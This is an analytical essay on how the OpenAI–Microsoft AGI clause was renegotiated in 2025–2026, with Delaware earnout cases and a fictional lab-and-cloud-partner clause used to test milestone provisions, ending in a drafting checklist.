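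Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030, according to Reuters' *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025). OpenAI had less time because its investors wanted the restructuring soon. But the existing contract contained the AGI clause, so abandoning the talks would have left Microsoft exposed to an AGI declaration for another five years.

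The strength of OpenAI's threat to declare AGI is hard to judge. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of an AI coding agent. Programming is a small part of "most economically valuable work", so the agent would have been weak evidence of AGI under the Charter's definition. Microsoft also reportedly had a say over the profit test and could have sued. Some of its executives had thought from the start that the clause was "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it signed anyway.

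A threat can be useful in a negotiation even if it would probably fail in court. A lawsuit could have left Microsoft's customers unsure for years whether it had the right to sell them OpenAI's newest models. Microsoft had good reason to make concessions to avoid one, even if it expected to win.

### The reported threats

Most of what is known about the mid-2025 talks comes from unnamed sources, and each side had an interest in looking ready to walk away. According to The Sun, The Information reported in June that Microsoft had asked OpenAI to remove the AGI clause and that OpenAI had refused. The Decoder writes that Microsoft withheld its approval of the restructuring to get the clause removed.

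OpenAI reportedly considered the "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law. Axios pointed out that this could backfire by bringing tighter government oversight of OpenAI as well.

The AGI clause was only one of several disputes. The companies discussed giving Microsoft from 20% to 49% of the restructured business, according to Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement*. OpenAI reportedly offered about 33% if Microsoft gave up its rights to future profits. The companies also argued over Windsurf, a coding start-up OpenAI planned to buy. Their 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to any technology OpenAI acquired, but Windsurf competed with Microsoft's GitHub. OpenAI suggested that exempting Windsurf might save both companies trouble with regulators.

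Meanwhile, each company was finding alternatives to the other. Microsoft hired senior AI staff and began offering xAI's Grok model on its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI arranged to buy computing power from Oracle and Google. These alternatives made it more believable that either company would leave the partnership, but they also meant each had less to lose if the other left.

On 11 September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding. Their three-sentence joint statement on Microsoft's blog (2025) included no terms. The companies announced the binding agreement on 28 October.

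### The October 2025 agreement

The new agreement split Microsoft's rights into parts and gave each its own end date. OpenAI announced these terms:

- **Models and products:** Microsoft's rights run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- **Research IP:** Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods until the expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.
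- **Revenue share:** OpenAI pays Microsoft until the panel verifies AGI, but spreads the payments over a longer period.
- **Azure's exclusive API:** An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. OpenAI's API stays exclusive to Azure until AGI.
- **Microsoft's own work:** Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, limits apply to the computing power behind those models. The companies set the limits well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

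The most important change was to Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products. In 2023 OpenAI had said publicly that its licences to Microsoft excluded AGI. Under the new terms, Microsoft would receive OpenAI's models for seven more years, even if one of them was AGI. The companies didn't publish the "safety guardrails" or name anyone who would decide whether they were appropriate.

Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. Without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%, close to the third that OpenAI had reportedly offered in June. Microsoft may therefore have used most of its leverage to secure access to technology rather than a larger stake.

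The new agreement allowed OpenAI to restructure, develop products with other companies, release some open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and serve US national security customers through any cloud. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, and its rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

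Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that Microsoft had made a major concession on cloud computing but got something worth more in return. He noted that Microsoft had already been struggling to meet OpenAI's demand for computing power. The concession therefore seems smaller, since Microsoft gave up a right to supply computing power that it didn't have enough of.

#### What counted as research IP

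The AGI trigger still affects more than it first seems to, because research IP includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only," according to OpenAI's announcement. For other models, research IP excludes the weights, the architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning them, so Microsoft kept its rights to these.

Suppose OpenAI had built an AGI in 2027 and used it only to speed up its own research. Microsoft would have lost its rights to the model once the panel verified that it was AGI, because internal models counted as research IP. If OpenAI had then sold the model to customers, the model would presumably have counted as a product, and Microsoft could have used it until 2032.

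Nolan reports that Microsoft would have no access at all to the weights or core architecture of research models, but the published wording suggests that Microsoft did have rights to them until AGI or 2030. Only the contract could settle this. Access to research models is one of the most valuable points in the agreement for a lab whose best model may spend months in internal use before release.

### What a verified declaration would still have changed

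The table compares Microsoft's rights under the October terms with the position after the April amendment.

| Right or duty | October 2025 terms, before AGI | October 2025 terms, after AGI | After April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive | Continues through 2032, apparently without exclusivity | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to research IP | Through 2030 at the latest | End | Not announced |
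| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Continue | End | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |
| Azure's exclusive right to the API | Yes | Ends | Ended |
| Limits on computing power when Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | Apply | End when OpenAI declares AGI | Not announced |
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | About 27% | No change | No change announced |

After October 2025, a verified declaration of AGI could still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's methods, but no longer its main licence. The April amendment ended the exclusivity anyway. OpenAI immediately got much of what a declaration would have given it, without having to build AGI.

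### The February 2026 statement

OpenAI's deals with Amazon strained the October terms within months. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, according to a TechCrunch timeline republished by index.vn. On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, part of it conditional, and said it would have exclusive rights to host some of OpenAI's newer technology.

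OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement the same day. According to OpenAI (2026), that day's announcements did not change the October terms, and partnerships like Amazon's "were always contemplated". Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue earned through other clouds.

The statement drew a distinction between stateless and stateful services that was worth a lot of money. Azure was to remain the exclusive provider of "stateless" APIs, which treat every request as new, so the customer's software has to resend any information the model needs. A stateful service keeps information from earlier requests, which suits AI agents that work on a task for hours. Amazon's deal concerned stateful technology and Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents.

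Agents with memory are hard to separate from stateless requests in practice, because an agent still has to send requests to a model, and each of those may be stateless. The companies agreed that any stateless request arising from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure. A customer could therefore have bought an agent from Amazon that relied on Microsoft's computers for every request to the model.

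The companies also confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached had not changed. Some of Amazon's money reportedly might depend on AGI, so Microsoft may have wanted public assurance that any definition OpenAI agreed with Amazon did not affect Microsoft's own contract.

In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal. It never sued.

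### The April 2026 amendment

The companies replaced the old terms on 27 April 2026, two months after confirming them. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same text. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

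Sam Altman and Satya Nadella negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), the core of the bargain was that Microsoft gave up its exclusivity and, in return, no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products. That share had reportedly been 20%.

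OpenAI products will also launch first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the "and" means Microsoft keeps its right to go first if it could support a product but chooses not to, which might let it delay a launch elsewhere. Foley paraphrases the condition as "unable or unwilling", which is probably what the companies meant. Drafters should check that the contract doesn't repeat the announcement's wording.

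#### Did the companies end the AGI clause?

The end of the AGI clause is inferred from the April text's phrase about technology progress, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls "an apparent reference" to the clause. The text doesn't mention AGI, and neither company announced that the clause was over. Willison also wrote only that it "appeared to end" that day.

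The phrase applies only to OpenAI's payments. The end of exclusivity removed most of what AGI could otherwise have changed, but the companies didn't mention Microsoft's rights to research IP. Microsoft might keep those rights through 2030, might have lost them in April, or might still lose them if a panel verifies AGI. The last possibility is unlikely given that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, though he was speaking at a press briefing and represents only one of the two parties.

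Several accounts of the amendment describe an older version of the clause. Willison writes that it made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void" once AGI arrived, and The Decoder writes that it secured those rights only until AGI. This fairly describes OpenAI's position in 2023, but from October 2025 the main licence would have survived AGI. Foley says OpenAI and Microsoft would decide together when AGI had arrived, but OpenAI would have declared it and outside experts would have verified it. The timeline on index.vn gives a calendar end date for the exclusive partnership, but the exclusivity ended immediately. The 2032 date applies to the non-exclusive licence that replaced it.

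Microsoft held nearly all the rights that AGI could have ended. The known exception was the limit on computing power, which protected OpenAI from being overtaken by a partner using OpenAI's own IP. That limit would have ended once OpenAI declared AGI.

As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a further amendment. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) presents the changes as new in late July, but the terms date from April.

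### How much the trigger was worth

The revenue share is the easiest part of the trigger to value. *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* (Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo) reports that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. If OpenAI's revenue in spring 2026 was about $2 billion a month, a verified finding of AGI would have saved the company $400 million a month, or $4.8 billion a year. If revenue had stayed at that level, the savings from May 2026 to the end of 2030 would have totaled $22.4 billion.

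In May 2026 The Information reported that the April amendment capped OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft at $38 billion. Reuters couldn't verify the figure, and neither company has published one. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* estimates that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Together these figures imply that OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without a cap, which is 20% of $675 billion in revenue.

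The yearly revenues in this table are invented, but they add up to that $675 billion. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | 20% share without a cap | Payment with a $38 billion cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| 2027 | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| 2028 | 120 | 24 | 17 |
| 2029 | 190 | 38 | 0 |
| 2030 | 260 | 52 | 0 |
| Total | 675 | 135 | 38 |

If a panel had verified AGI on 1 January 2028, OpenAI would have saved $114 billion without the cap but only $17 billion with it, because under the cap it would have stopped paying during 2028 anyway. If OpenAI put the chance of verification at one in four on that date and zero at any other time, the trigger was worth about $28 billion to it without the cap and about $4 billion with it.

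These numbers assume that the cap runs from the start of 2026, that a dollar in 2030 is worth the same as a dollar today, and that verification would have stopped every later payment. The cap may cover a different period. The October agreement also spread payments over a longer period, so OpenAI might still have owed money that Microsoft had earned before AGI. A drafter should say whether a trigger ends the right to earn money or the duty to pay money already earned. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* claims that the October agreement extended the revenue share to 2032, which would make the trigger worth more, but neither company has confirmed this.

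The estimate covers only the revenue share. Research IP might have been worth more to Microsoft if it was trying to build its own AGI, but that IP has no public price.

#### Why Microsoft could accept a cap

On these figures, OpenAI traded a chance of saving $114 billion for a near-certain saving of $97 billion. That looks so good for OpenAI that Microsoft's agreement needs explaining.

Both companies may have been satisfied with the cap because they disagreed about how fast OpenAI would grow. If revenue stays at $2 billion a month, OpenAI never reaches the cap, and Microsoft gives up nothing by accepting it. OpenAI expected to grow quickly, so it would have valued the cap at tens of billions of dollars.

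A deal over the AGI trigger alone would have been much harder to reach. If OpenAI believed AGI was near, it would have wanted a lot in return for giving up the trigger, while Nadella, who doubted that anyone would reach AGI, would have offered little. The cap let Microsoft offer something that OpenAI may have valued far more than Microsoft did.

Microsoft also had other interests in OpenAI's success. It owned roughly a quarter of the company, so it retained an indirect stake in about a quarter of any money it gave up. It was also earning more from OpenAI as a cloud customer than from the revenue share. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. The revenue share, at 20% of $24 billion a year, would be $4.8 billion, only about a fifth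 as much. Microsoft also needed OpenAI to be able to pay for its future cloud orders. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, over seven times the reported cap.

### Why they dropped the trigger

The dispute over Amazon best explains the timing of the talks. The Information reported that their immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud. The amendment resolved the dispute by ending Microsoft's exclusivity, after which reaching AGI would change much less in the contract. Foley notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly agreeing to what was already happening.

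OpenAI's hopes of listing its shares explain the cap better than they explain the end of the trigger. In May, some OpenAI executives thought a listing could come as early as the end of 2026, and Reuters reported that a cap could help the company's pitch to investors. But new stockholders would have had little reason to dislike a clause that might one day cut OpenAI's costs. They would have worried about a long lawsuit over whether it applied. The companies emphasised "certainty" and "greater predictability", which fits this explanation, though companies use such words about almost any contract.

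The vagueness of AGI is a weaker explanation for the timing. The definition was no clearer in October 2025, when the companies kept it, or in February, when they confirmed it. Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. According to The Decoder, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later preferred to talk about building an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came. The vague definition probably made the clause easier to give up, because OpenAI couldn't be confident of winning a dispute over it.

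Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, a research firm, suggested other motives to Foley. Wes Miller thought the amendment would help with regulators worried about Microsoft locking in customers, and saw it as an acknowledgement that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. David Berry pointed to Microsoft's growing work with Anthropic. An exclusive licence is worth less when customers want several companies' models, so Microsoft had less reason to defend it.

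### What the public lost

According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the AGI clause was meant to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities, and it also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft. In both renegotiations, the companies treated the clause mainly as leverage.

The public lost most of this protection in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI. The press reported the end of the clause six months later. The April amendment may have removed the remaining protection by letting Microsoft keep OpenAI's research methods through 2030 even if AGI arrived first. That change should matter more than the revenue share to anyone worried about dangerous methods spreading to more companies.

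The original clause kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence but didn't stop OpenAI from selling AGI itself. Its value as a safeguard depended on OpenAI's nonprofit board being willing to declare AGI and being more careful with the technology than Microsoft would have been.

Removing the clause also had a benefit. While it was in force, both companies stood to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on whether OpenAI had built AGI, so neither was a reliable source on how capable OpenAI's models were. OpenAI's executives can now argue in public about whether they have built AGI, as Brockman did in September, without starting a contract dispute.

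The public had some representation in the October restructuring, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Nolan that he had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. Neither office is publicly known to have taken part in the April amendment. OpenAI's nonprofit could probably have refused both deals, but the company wanted them and the two boards largely overlapped.

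A drafter can keep companies from bargaining away a public protection by separating it from their payment terms. Larkspur and Dunmore, the fictional lab and its cloud partner, could still change their payments whenever they like. But to extend Dunmore's licence to a model that had passed the engineering test, they would need written consent from an independent safety institute that had signed the contract and received no money from either company.

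## Testing a draft provision before signing it

Larkspur and Dunmore can easily fix a bad clause before they sign it. Afterwards, each needs the other's agreement to change it, and a court will rarely add a protection that one of them forgot to ask for. Delaware lawsuits about company acquisitions show this. The buyer often pays part of the price, called an earnout, only if the business later reaches a milestone. Since the buyer runs the business after the sale, it largely controls whether it owes the money.

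### Auris and Johnson & Johnson

Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion up front and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones, according to *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in the dispute that followed. Eight milestones were clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration, and two were sales targets.

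J&J was already developing a competing robot, Verb, so Auris negotiated some protection. J&J had to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain the clearances, which the contract defined as J&J's usual practice for its own "priority medical device products". It also couldn't act to avoid an earnout, or let the cost of earnouts influence its decisions.

Within days of taking over, J&J made Auris's main robot, iPlatform, compete against Verb. More than 80 Auris employees had to leave their milestone work to prepare. iPlatform won, but J&J decided to combine the two projects, even though it expected this to delay the launch by a year. J&J's chief executive asked why the combined robot was valued lower than the two separate ones. The chief financial officer replied that the estimate still assumed J&J would pay every Auris milestone, and that it looked better without that assumption. J&J shelved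 iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid an earnout.

In September 2024 the Court of Chancery found that J&J had broken its promises about iPlatform. It also found fraud, because J&J had described a separate $100 million milestone as almost certain without disclosing that a patient had died in a related study. The judgment came to just over $1 billion, including $900 million for breach of contract. The court calculated the $900 million by multiplying each missed payment by the chance of success the companies had assumed when they made the deal. That gave 75% of $400 million for the first iPlatform clearance and 80% of $750 million for five others.

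The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this in January 2026 but reversed the award for the first clearance. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) puts that award at $300 million. The contract required a "510(k)" clearance, which is for devices similar to one already on the market. After the sale, the FDA decided that the iPlatform robot was too new for a 510(k) and needed a different kind of clearance, called De Novo. The trial judge had treated the two as equivalent because J&J had expected the switch to add only 60 days. The Supreme Court disagreed because the companies could have foreseen the change and written "510(k) or any successor or alternative pathway" into the contract, but didn't.

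The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former stockholders. The stockholders lost $300 million because a few words were missing from the contract, but they won $600 million under its efforts clause.

The same thing could happen to an AI contract that names a benchmark. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) passes on advice to plan for a regulator eliminating, replacing or modifying the approval named in a contract, and whoever runs a benchmark can change or withdraw it in the same way. New technology causes similar trouble. LeGrow relies on an older case about a company that had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service". The regulator later created a new class of mobile licence, and the court refused to extend the promise to it.

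The Auris lawsuit began in October 2020 and took more than five years. Someone who only wants money can wait that long, but an AI model would be obsolete long before the judgment.

A court can act faster if the contract gives it something specific to enforce. In 2021 the games company Krafton bought a studio, Unknown Worlds, for $500 million plus an earnout of up to $250 million. The contract left the studio's three leaders in control of its operations and let Krafton dismiss them only for cause. According to *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), when a new game looked likely to trigger the earnout, Krafton's chief executive asked an AI chatbot for a takeover strategy. Krafton locked the studio out of its publishing platform and, on 1 July 2025, dismissed all three leaders.

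Less than nine months later, the court put the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, back in charge and extended the earnout period by the 258 days he had missed. It could do this partly because the contract let either side seek an order to perform instead of damages. The court left open whether Krafton had acted to avoid the earnout, and it never had to decide because the two sides settled by 1 July 2026, on terms Krafton did not disclose (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). Gill then left again (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*).

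### An invented draft

The clause below is fictional. As before, Dunmore's exclusivity is worth $40 million a month to it.

> 1. The Milestone occurs when a Larkspur model completes, without human help, at least 400 of the 500 jobs in a sealed engineering test.
> 2. Larkspur may declare that the Milestone has occurred. A panel of five experts will decide by majority vote, within 60 days, whether the declaration is correct. Each company appoints two experts, and those four appoint the fifth.
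> 3. When the panel confirms the Milestone, Dunmore's exclusive right to sell Larkspur's models to businesses ends. Dunmore keeps a non-exclusive licence.
> 4. The exclusive right ends on 1 January 2030 even if the Milestone has not occurred.
> 5. The companies may amend or delete this clause in writing if the holders of 75% of Larkspur's voting shares approve.

The draft has at least one serious fault in each of the following situations, even though it looks reasonable and has all five parts of a milestone provision.

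### Nobody declares the milestone

On 1 July 2028 Larkspur has a model that could complete 430 of the jobs, but Larkspur declares nothing. Dunmore keeps its exclusivity for another 18 months, until the outer date. That extra exclusivity is worth $720 million, and Dunmore could offer Larkspur a share of the money to stay silent.

Delaware law wouldn't help much. LeGrow cites a rule that a party with discretion to decide whether a condition has occurred must decide in good faith. But the only other party to this contract is Dunmore, which benefits from the silence and so has no reason to sue.

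The repair is to test the model whether or not Larkspur asks:

> Every January and July, an outside firm will run a new set of 500 jobs of similar difficulty on Larkspur's most capable model, including any model that Larkspur uses only internally. A score of 400 or more counts as a declaration. If the firm stops offering the test, the panel will choose the closest replacement.

If each job costs $4,000 to commission, two new sets a year cost $4 million, about the value of three days of exclusivity. The risk to Larkspur's secrecy is a bigger drawback, because outsiders would handle its best unreleased model twice a year. The companies might also argue about whether a new set was easier than the last one, which the firm could check by running an older model on both.

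### Larkspur declares too early

Under the draft, Dunmore loses its exclusivity only if the panel confirms Larkspur's declaration. But Larkspur could make another declaration the day after the panel rejects one. Business customers might hesitate to sign with Dunmore while a declaration was pending, and Larkspur could use their hesitation to demand better terms.

Larkspur could also pass the test by luck. Suppose its model has a 76% chance of completing each job, independently of the others, so it completes 380 on average. A single run has about a 2% chance of reaching 400. If Larkspur runs the test 20 times and submits the best result, its chance of passing rises to about one in three.

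Dunmore shouldn't count on a judge to stop this. LeGrow describes a contract that required the drug company Glaxo to pay royalties until certain patent claims expired, but excluded any "disclaimed" claims. Glaxo itself disclaimed the key patent to stop paying. Delaware's Supreme Court let it do so because the contract's wording allowed it.

> Between scheduled tests, Larkspur may declare the Milestone only by a written notice that its board has approved. Only the first run under the outside firm's supervision counts. If the panel rejects the declaration, Larkspur pays the panel's fees and must wait for the next scheduled test.

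This repair sometimes penalizes an honest mistake. If the panel rejects a declaration in January and Larkspur improves the model enough to pass by 1 February, Larkspur still has to wait until July, and Dunmore keeps about $200 million worth of exclusivity that it should have lost.

### The panel can't reach a decision

Dunmore's two experts can reject every candidate for the fifth place on the panel. That would leave four members, who may split evenly, and the draft has no rule for what happens on day 61.

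Either company could also deny the panel access to the model. Larkspur could cite security, though it would usually want a quick confirmation. Dunmore is the greater risk, because Larkspur's models run on Dunmore's computers and Dunmore could claim to have none free for the panel.

> If the four experts have not appointed a fifth within ten days, a named arbitration body will do so. Dunmore will provide the computers the panel needs. If the panel has not decided within 60 days, the Milestone counts as having occurred. Each day that Larkspur denies the panel access adds a day to the deadline.

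The last sentence copies the court's remedy in the Krafton case, where the sellers got back the days they had lost. The rule for day 61 favours Larkspur because Dunmore gains from delay. If silence counted as a rejection, Dunmore's experts would have a good reason to stall.

But the rule could also end Dunmore's exclusivity because of a model that doesn't justify ending it. If Dunmore sees a 10% chance of losing 20 months of exclusivity this way, its expected loss is $80 million, and it will want something in return. The companies should also name an arbitrator to settle what "human help" means, since a panel with only an expert's authority might leave that question to a court.

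### Dunmore reaches the milestone first

In March 2028 Dunmore's own model completes 410 jobs, while Larkspur's best completes 350. Nothing changes under the draft, because the trigger refers only to a Larkspur model. Dunmore still has the exclusive right to sell Larkspur's models, but its own is now better. It could tell its sales staff to ignore Larkspur's models, and Larkspur couldn't sell to businesses through anyone else until 2030.

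Dunmore could also have caused this result. It supplies Larkspur's computing power, so in a shortage it could have served its own AI team first. Larkspur would then have been in much the same position as Auris, whose owner was developing a rival robot, but without Auris's contractual protection.

Without an efforts clause, Larkspur would probably lose in court. In another case that LeGrow discusses, the seller of a business argued that the buyer should have spent at least $1 million on marketing to support an earnout. The court refused to add that duty because the seller could easily have asked for it in the contract.

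> The exclusive right also ends when Dunmore offers businesses a model of its own that completes at least 400 jobs. Dunmore will supply Larkspur with computing power at least as promptly as it supplies its own AI team, and will not act to delay the Milestone.

Comparing Larkspur with Dunmore's own team makes the duty easier to enforce than a promise of "reasonable efforts" alone. The Auris trial judge could compare iPlatform with a J&J orthopaedic surgery robot, which the company had never forced into a contest or combined with a rival project.

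The repair requires Dunmore to submit its own models to outside testing and give up some control over its computers when they are scarce. Dunmore might also keep a good model off the market to preserve its exclusivity, which Larkspur may not mind but Dunmore's customers would.

### Larkspur restructures or lists its shares

Larkspur moves its researchers into a new company, Larkspur Research, and prepares to list. A model that Larkspur Research trains might not count as "a Larkspur model". If it doesn't, the model can't trigger the Milestone, and Dunmore may have no right to sell it either. Larkspur and Dunmore would each have a case, with millions of dollars at stake, and neither could be sure of winning.

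A listing also changes the effect of the 75% rule. If the founders receive a special share with 76% of the votes, they can approve any amendment by themselves. If they don't, and the holders of only 70% of the shares vote, Larkspur can't pass any amendment, even one that corrects a typing error.

> "Larkspur" includes its affiliates and the successors to its business. "Larkspur model" includes any model that Larkspur derives from a Larkspur model. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast by stockholders other than the founders and Dunmore.

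The Auris contract had similar wording. It counted "derivatives of iPlatform", so a robot combining iPlatform and Verb could still have met the milestones.

A buyer that also has to accept this clause will pay less for Larkspur. A broader definition would make smaller deals harder too. If Larkspur sells a small model to a hospital group that develops it further, the hospital group's version shouldn't fall under Dunmore's exclusivity, so the definition covers only models that Larkspur, its affiliates or its successors derive.

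### Both companies want to delete the clause

Under the draft, Larkspur could still sell Dunmore permanent exclusivity for $1 billion if it ran short of cash. The stockholders would probably approve, since the money would make their shares safer. The clause would then disappear, as the AGI clause apparently did in April 2026.

Larkspur and Dunmore should be free to delete the clause if it only divides money between them. But Larkspur's founders also wanted to stop a single cloud company from controlling who could buy a system able to replace an engineering firm. The customers and competitors who would benefit from this limit have no vote, and raising the threshold to 90% wouldn't give them one, so the repair has to involve someone other than the stockholders.

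### Giving a third party notice or consent

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring provides a working model. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or sell material assets. It also needs approval for any charter change that would disproportionately harm the nonprofit's special shares, even one made through a merger. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, including a change of control or a material cut in its own rights.

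Notice is weaker than consent because it gives the attorney general time to investigate and perhaps go to court, but not a veto. The memorandum makes the notice more useful by treating it as unfiled if it lacks the required information, and by requiring the nonprofit to pay the reasonable costs of any experts the attorney general hires. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

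However, rewriting a commercial contract isn't one of the changes that require notice, so OpenAI apparently had no duty under that provision to warn California before it changed its Microsoft agreement in April 2026. A drafter who wants to protect a particular clause should name it.

Larkspur also needs to find someone to hold the right. No nonprofit controls it, so it can't rely on an attorney general. It could instead ask a foundation or an independent safety institute to sign the contract:

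> The companies may not delete this clause, or restore Dunmore's exclusive right after the Milestone, without the Institute's written consent. The Institute has 45 days to answer after it receives all the relevant facts. If it does not answer, it has consented.

The companies could deposit $3 million with a bank at signing to pay the Institute's outside experts, so the Institute never has to ask either company for money.

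The case for requiring the consent of an institute with no stake in the clause is that the two companies able to delete it would profit from doing so. The institute can ask whether the original reason for the clause still applies. Even if it usually approves changes, the companies have to justify them to a body that could refuse.

The main objection is that a veto deters investment. An investor who might have to rescue Larkspur in a hurry won't want to depend on the permission of a body that loses nothing if Larkspur fails. The Institute could also demand concessions unrelated to the clause, or take too long to decide. Delaware's attorney general took more than a year to review OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A company with three months' cash couldn't wait that long.

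OpenAI's experience suggests that investors will accept some outside control. It raised $110 billion in a funding round announced four months after it signed the California memorandum. But OpenAI was one of the most sought-after investments in the world, and a smaller lab might have to accept a lower price or drop the clause. The 45-day limit addresses much of the concern about delay, and because the veto covers only two decisions, Larkspur can still raise money in other ways. On those terms, requiring consent is probably worthwhile if the clause protects outsiders, but it isn't if the clause only divides revenue.

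### Checklist

1. **Define the event.**
   - Can both sides observe it, ideally before the model's release?
   - Can either side cause, delay or fake it?
   - What replaces the test if its owner changes or withdraws it?
   - Is there an outer date, and does the *earlier* date apply?
2. **Choose the certifier.**
   - Who can start an inquiry if nobody declares the event?
   - Who appoints the members and fills vacancies?
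   - What access, standard of proof and deadline do they have?
   - What happens if they reach no decision?
   - Who settles disputes about what the words mean?
3. **Settle what changes.**
   - Who holds each right before and after the trigger?
   - Does it move when the event happens, when someone declares it or when the certifier confirms it?
   - Do the parties still owe payments earned earlier?
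   - Who can ask a court to enforce the change?
4. **Check the power gained.**
   - Can the holder win a vote with one of its seats empty?
   - Does any other document take the power away?
   - Could the holder carry out its decision if staff or suppliers objected?
5. **Control amendment.**
   - Who can block a change today, and who could after a funding round, merger or listing?
   - Does the same rule protect every related document?
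   - Does the clause protect anyone who has no vote? If so, who can refuse consent for them?
6. **Prepare to renegotiate.**
   - What is the trigger worth to each side if revenue grows slowly, and if it grows quickly?
   - Can the parties change the payments without touching the public protections?
7. **Test the draft.**
   - Run all six situations with dates and dollar amounts.
   - Write down what each repair costs and who pays for it.
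   - Repeat the test before every restructuring or listing.
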